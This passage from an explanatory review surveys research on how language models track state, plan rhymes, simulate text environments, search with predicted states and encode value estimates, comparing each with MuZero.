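In the box texts, the answer is always a word that already appears in the text, so a model can often find it by attention without computing a new state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses a task that rules this out. The input is a series of reshufflings of three or five objects, and the model has to give the resulting order after each one. The main models were versions of Pythia-160M, pretrained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned on sequences of 100 reshufflings with the correct order as the target. Because the models were trained to output the state directly, the experiment shows how a transformer can track state, but not whether next-token prediction on text leads it to do so.

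Some of the models learned a method that combines neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Write $C_k(t)$ for the combined reshuffling that the network holds at position $t$ after $k$ layers. Each layer joins two neighbouring stretches:

$$C_k(t)=C_{k-1}(t-2^{k-1})\;C_{k-1}(t),$$

where writing two terms side by side means doing one reshuffling after the other. With eight reshufflings, the last position holds the combined effect of the last two after one layer, the last four after two layers and all eight after three. A hundred reshufflings need only seven such layers, because $2^7=128$. Until the last of these steps, the network holds no state at all at that position, only the net effect of a growing run of changes.

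Other models first computed whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the start, which requires only counting and rules out half of the possible orders. They then used a pairing method to find the right order among those left.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers ran each model on a sequence whose first reshuffling had been changed, then restored the correct activations for part of the sequence, one layer at a time. The stretch they had to restore to recover the right answer grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if the models used the pairing method. Linear probes for the order were also accurate on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the reshufflings step by step.

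Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain pairing method, which was usually more accurate on long sequences, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to start with the even-or-odd shortcut. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained. With either method, accuracy was near perfect up to roughly the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply.

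Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't build up states in this way because the box texts name every object. That seems plausible, and it means the two studies don't conflict. A transformer can learn to compute a state that the text never spells out, but it may never learn to if looking back at a few words gives the right answer often enough.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

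A model that predicts one token at a time might also represent what it will write later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model whose training went well beyond next-token prediction. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers looked at the model's features, which are directions or components in its activations that respond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, it ended the line with "green". The words leading up to the ending changed as well, so the model was using the planned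 word to build the sentence.

Next-token training can encourage a network to plan ahead, even though it scores the network on one token at a time. Rofin and colleagues showed for Othello that errors in later predictions also train the activations at earlier positions. In a poem, representing the rhyme early makes the rest of the line easier to predict. But an experiment on a chat model can't establish that pretraining alone was enough to produce this planning. The planning is also much simpler than MuZero's search. The model represented a couple of candidate words in advance, but the experiment did not show it comparing the consequences of each.

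More recent models seem to do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nobody has shown how much of this ability depends on an internal picture of the situation. The Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations at intermediate layers into readable concepts, may help answer this. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning, though they present it as an early result.

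### The prospect of a complete account

In all these studies, researchers choose a fact and test whether the model represents it. None lists everything a language model keeps track of. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to reach a complete account by breaking networks down into understandable parts and describing how they work together. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that the team has shifted its priorities away from this goal over the past year because current safety work needs its help. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten, and developers increasingly need to find out why models have misbehaved. The team now prioritises research that could help within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour from a model's activations and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team had already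 described making a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Others are more hopeful about understanding networks part by part. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes the earlier belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons largely to flaws in an old image model and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

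Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it held for language models, it would make world representations much easier to find, but researchers would still have to test which ones a model uses. Tang and colleagues could read two records of the same removal from CodeLlama's activations, and they had to erase each in turn to learn which one the model used.

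## Language models as simulators for planning, and whether they estimate value

Besides probing a language model's activations for facts, researchers can describe a situation and an action and ask the model to describe the result. The model then does a similar job to MuZero's dynamics function, except that it represents states as text that people can read and check. MuZero also uses value estimates when it plans, but the next-token training objective has no term for those.

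### Predicting the next state

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested language models as simulators in five environments where both the actions and the results are text. They compared prompted models with two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on records of actions and results from each environment. For four of the environments, they recorded GPT-4o acting in 40,000 to 70,000 episodes each. For StableToolBench, they used a public collection of 160,000 single exchanges. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly, including a signal for whether the task had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model in most of the tests. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

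| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Prompting alone gives moderate accuracy in the first two environments, so the models had already learned something about how such environments respond to actions before fine-tuning. The scores probably understate how much they had learned, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. Three examples raised GPT-5's score in SciWorld from 13% to 49%, and three examples are too few to have taught it that much science. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning must also come from learning each environment's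 wording.

Planning depends on a series of predictions. If a simulator is right 98.6% of the time and its errors are independent, about a third of 30-step sequences will contain at least one mistake. Li and colleagues therefore had agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulators and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. For the Qwen simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop's search results are hard to predict, and giving the simulator real ones at the start raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

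However, the ratio can hide errors. In SciWorld, GPT-4 Turbo completed 36.8% of the real tasks and 50.0% of the simulated ones. When the simulated runs were replayed in the real environment, 36.6% succeeded, which gives a high ratio of 0.99. But at least 13 in every 100 runs had succeeded only in the simulator, and a planner relying on it would have accepted those plans.

How well the simulators worked also depended on which agents had produced their training data. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often strays from the task, had a ratio of about 0.7 in SciWorld and TextWorld but only 0.16 in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues trained one simulator on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, from 0.49 to 0.81. The average ratio for the four agents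 left out of the mixed data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the average for the four included agents barely changed. MuZero's model has the same weakness, since He and colleagues found it most accurate for the policy that had produced its training data.

Accuracy kept improving with more data for longer in the less predictable environments. It levelled off at about 20,000 episodes in the first three environments and at about 70,000 in WebShop, but was still rising at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones in the structured environments. In ALFWorld, agents' success rates inside the simulator stayed close to those in the real environment even with new layouts and new types of room, so the simulator had not merely memorised particular rooms.

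### Whether the predictions help an agent

In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues let the agent buy only if the simulator first predicted that the purchase would succeed. With up to ten such checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. All seven agents improved, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.6 percentage points with two checks and 7.9 with fifty.

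Next-state prediction can also be a stage in training the agent itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started from records of experts doing a task. At each step, they had the language model propose other actions, tried those actions in the environment and recorded the results, such as the error message after someone enters an invalid date. The model first learned to predict all these results, using the loss

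$$L=-\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the text that followed action $a$ in situation $s$. It then learned to copy the experts' actions. No step in this process used a reward. Zhang and colleagues call it "implicit world modeling" because the predictions stay inside the agent's own network, but the loss asks for the next state by name, so the result is not an implicit world model in the sense defined earlier.

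The first stage improved on plain imitation for all three models and on all eight benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B went from 41.8% to 60.2% in WebShop and from 78.1% to 83.6% in ALFWorld, but gained only one point on answering questions with a search engine. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 63.3% to 78.1%. Reinforcement learning also reached higher final scores from this starting point than from imitation alone in all three environments tested. Li and colleagues also found that training on next states before reinforcement learning helped, with a 15% gain in SciWorld.

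These gains make sense, because expert records never show what follows a bad action. But they don't show that the finished agent predicts the results of its actions before choosing. The first stage also familiarises the network with the environment's pages and messages, which could help by itself. Training a second network on the same pages, but paired with actions that didn't produce them, would help separate the two explanations.

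An agent with accurate predictions can still use them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models try out actions in a simulator before acting in four tasks, including Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Average success still fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing the models to simulate before acting lowered scores further.

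Qian and colleagues found that the agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread what the simulation showed. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, because simulated actions counted towards the same step limit as real ones. The models also predate the current generation. In the WebShop experiment, by contrast, a fixed rule decided when to consult the simulator and how to use its output. MuZero doesn't leave these decisions to its network either. Its search algorithm runs before every move and determines how each prediction affects the choice.

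### A search over predicted text

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, combined a language model with the same kind of search. Their system, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), uses one model, LLaMA-33B in the main experiments, both to propose or rate actions and to predict their results. One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The table compares RAP's Blocksworld version with MuZero:

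| Part of the search | MuZero | RAP in Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| State | A learned vector | A written description of the blocks |
| Available actions | All actions, with illegal ones excluded only at the root | Legal moves that a program lists at every state |
| Next state | The dynamics function computes it | The language model predicts the changes and a program applies them |
| Reward | The dynamics function predicts it | The action's log-probability plus a score for goal conditions met |
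| Exploration bonus | Depends on visit counts and the learned policy | Depends on visit counts alone |
| Estimate for a new state | A learned value function | Further simulated moves, up to an end state |
| Amount of search | 50 or 800 simulations per move | 10 or 20 per problem |
| Final choice | Based on visit counts at the root | Usually the path with the highest reward |
| Learning from the search | Trains all three networks | None |

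At each node, RAP follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the action's result, and $w$ sets how much the search explores. MuZero's formula multiplies a similar bonus by the policy's prior probability for the action. That prior loses influence as visits accumulate, so a strong result can overcome it. RAP puts the language model's preference into the reward instead, where it keeps counting however long the search runs. A correct but unusual plan therefore carries a permanent penalty.

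RAP differs from MuZero mainly in having no trained value function. To judge a new state, it simulates further moves with the language model, each time picking the move with the best immediate reward. Errors in the predicted states can accumulate over these moves, whereas MuZero stops at the new state and evaluates it with its value function. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes another system, ReST-MCTS*, that is closer to MuZero because it uses a value model to score each partial chain of reasoning.

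RAP solved every Blocksworld problem that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. When the same language model wrote its plans directly, it solved 17%, 2% and 0%. The difference overstates how much the model's predictions helped, because RAP also had two things that direct planning lacked: a program listing the legal moves and a reward based on how much of the goal it had reached.

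The maths results are a better guide to what the language model adds by itself, because there it proposed sub-questions as actions, answered them to produce new states and rated its own steps. Search helped much less than in Blocksworld. With ten rounds of search, RAP solved 48.6% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 46.8% for a vote among ten ordinary answers. Combining the answers from all the rounds raised RAP's score to 51.6%.

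### Extracting rules for an ordinary planner

Searching with a language model is slow because every imagined step requires running the model. An alternative is to extract the rules a network has learned and give them to a conventional planning program. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, did this with small transformers trained from scratch.

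STRIPS is a long-established format for planning problems. A state is the set of simple facts that are currently true. Each action has a list of facts that must hold beforehand, a list it makes true and a list it makes false, so the next state is

$$s'=(s\cup \mathrm{add}(a))\setminus \mathrm{del}(a).$$

For example, stacking block A on block B requires that the hand holds A and that nothing is on B. Afterwards, A is on B, nothing is on A and the hand is empty. The facts "holding A" and "nothing on B" become false.

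The networks trained on sequences of action names, with a label for whether each action was possible at that point. The sequences never listed the facts in between. They did include special actions that set up the starting facts, and test actions at the end, each of which is possible only if a certain fact is true. A network that predicts these labels correctly must therefore track the facts. Núñez-Molina and colleagues then recovered a STRIPS model in three steps:

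1. After every action in the training sequences, they used the network's predictions for the test actions to reconstruct the full state.
2. They listed a fact as a requirement of an action if it was true before at least 95% of that action's appearances.
3. They listed a fact as an effect if the most frequent result of the action was to make it true, or to make it false.

In Blocksworld with eight blocks, two standard transformers perfectly labelled over 99% of the training sequences, which had up to 50 actions each, not counting special actions. On sequences of up to 200 actions, the networks perfectly labelled only 24% and 36%. A planner using rules extracted from the short sequences still solved every test problem, but it solved none when the researchers extracted the rules from the long sequences.

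So a network can learn the rules and still get the state wrong in a long sequence, as the taxi network trained on random walks did. The extraction removes many of these errors by taking a majority over a large number of cases, and the planner then applies the resulting rules exactly. The 24% and 36% also look worse than they are, because one wrong label makes the whole sequence count as a failure.

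A third transformer, with a different form of attention, managed the long sequences as well. If $S(i,j)$ is the match between actions $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it gives the earlier action $j$ the weight

$$S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\big(1-S(i,k)\big).$$

Any good match after $j$ pushes this weight towards zero, so attention concentrates on the most recent relevant action, which in STRIPS determines whether a fact is true now. This network labelled 99.8% of the long Blocksworld sequences perfectly, and the rules extracted from it worked for planning whichever sequences the researchers used.

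The experiment gave the networks advantages that ordinary text does not. About half of the domain actions in the training sequences were impossible and labelled as such, whereas a game transcript contains only legal moves. The researchers also knew from the test actions which facts to ask about, but nobody could list everything a general-purpose language model might know.

### How text can carry information about value

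All these methods concern what happens next, not how well things will go. The next-token loss has no reward term that would teach a model to estimate how well things will go. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) contrasts ordinary pretraining, which fits a fixed collection of text, with reinforcement learning, which raises the expected reward of outputs the model generates.

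But people usually write and act with goals, and their text often records whether they succeeded. If every thread on a computer help forum ended with "solved" or "unsolved", and "solved" counted as a reward of 1 with no discounting, the value of an unfinished thread would be the probability that it will end in "solved". A model with the lowest possible next-token loss would give "solved" exactly that probability when the final word is due. Estimating this probability earlier in the thread would also help the model predict the replies. Chess transcripts that end with the result work the same way.

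The value here is the chance that the people in the thread will solve the problem. If the model took over from a skilled technician and gave worse advice, fewer threads would end in "solved" than its estimate implied. MuZero's targets come from its own games, so its estimates adjust as its play changes. Much text also never mentions the outcome, and in those cases the next-token loss does little to train the model to estimate it.

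People's choices are a second source of information. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first, $V(s)$ is the value of the situation, and a smaller $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If someone picks A 75% of the time and B the rest, and $\beta$ is 1, then A is worth $\ln 3\approx1.1$ more than B. The values could be 1.1 and 0, or 101.1 and 100, so choices between actions don't show whether the situation is good.

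### Reading a value function into the output

A language model turns each token's score, called a logit, into a probability with a formula of the same form. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses this to argue that next-token training is mathematically equivalent to inferring the rewards behind recorded behaviour, with the logits as the $Q$ values. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier version of this result and its main assumption, that the training text shows near-optimal expert behaviour. Ordinary text includes bad advice, lies and the writing of people with conflicting goals, so the reward that best explains all of it may be little more than a reward for writing typical text.

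Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that any language model's logits are the optimal $Q$ values for some reward, though perhaps not a well-behaved one. This must hold even for a network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned to estimate anything. The claim is more informative for models trained on human preferences, because the preference data constrain the reward.

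Their analysis concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one. It compares the trained model $\pi$ with the model before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then for each token $a_t$

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

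A token whose probability went up in training is one that brings a reward or leads to a better position. Adding up the terms for a whole answer makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\text{total reward}=V(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_0$ is the prompt. Suppose the sums for two answers are 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards differ by 0.2 whatever $V(s_0)$ is, and the model of preferences behind DPO then predicts that people will choose the first answer about 55% of the time.

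$V(s_0)$ cancels in every comparison, so the preference data don't determine it. DPO can therefore teach a model which of two answers is better without teaching it whether it is likely to answer well. MuZero's value targets do determine the overall level of value, which its search needs to compare different positions. The $V$ in these equations also differs from MuZero's value because it includes the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

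One way to test the formula is to use the change in log-probability to pick good steps during reasoning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried this on maths problems as a baseline for their own method. At each paragraph, a model generated four continuations and kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over three models, this solved 63.5% of the problems, while choosing among the four at random solved 66.1%. The implied values may have been no use here because the formula assumes that training has reached its optimum, which real training doesn't.

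### Probes for expected success

For their main method, Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict value from the model's activations. They define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly, which matches MuZero's kind of value with a reward of 1 at the end. They then tested the probe on the prompt alone.

The probe predicted success modestly better than chance. Across four models and two benchmarks, it gave a randomly chosen problem that the model went on to solve a higher value than a randomly chosen failure about 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking problems by question length reached 62%, and for one model on maths problems it did better than the probe, at 77% to 71%. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

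The probe did almost as well with under 1% of a layer's activations as with all of them. Xu and colleagues then set the most important 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0% when they did this in the second layer, and to 1.2% when they did it in the fifth. Zeroing random activations made little difference. The model's performance on simple factual questions hardly changed when the important activations were zeroed in the second layer.

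This is weaker than the evidence from Othello-GPT, where edits produced the moves that the new board allowed. Here the edit only made the model worse, which could happen if those numbers have some other function that reasoning depends on. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected numbers may overlap with ones that are unusually large throughout the network, and call the results preliminary. The evidence would be more convincing if raising or lowering the estimated chance of success produced a matching change in behaviour, such as making the model switch to a different approach.

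They also trained probes to detect changes in value from one paragraph to the next, estimating the true changes by having the model finish the answer many times from each point. Using these probes to choose among the four continuations solved 72.3% of the problems, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative, which asked the model how likely each continuation was to be correct. So the activations hold enough information about progress to guide a simple search. But the researchers had to train the probes on known outcomes, whereas MuZero's own network outputs a value. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers can detect reward signals in the activations of OLMo, Llama and Mistral models.

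### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of the models Xu and colleagues probed had been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that next-token prediction produced the value estimates. In two models trained from the same base model in separate reinforcement learning runs, the positions holding value information overlapped more than chance would explain. Both models might have inherited those positions from the base model, which would suggest that next-token prediction contributed to the estimates. But two models with a common origin would also overlap if the probe tends to select numbers that are large throughout the network.

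There is more evidence about how a world model affects reinforcement learning than about the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was unstable and worked worst when they applied it directly to a model, without either kind of preparatory training. Gupta and Leslie's Rubik's Cube networks also improved more from reinforcement learning when they had first been trained to predict the cube's state. In both cases, the models first learned how actions change the state, and reinforcement learning then improved how they used that knowledge.

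Researchers have done little to test whether rewards also improve that knowledge, or whether they make a model discard facts that don't affect its score, as MuZero can. A fairly simple test would use a game or text world with a known state. Researchers could run the same probes for state and value on one model before and after reinforcement learning, and include facts that never affect the reward.
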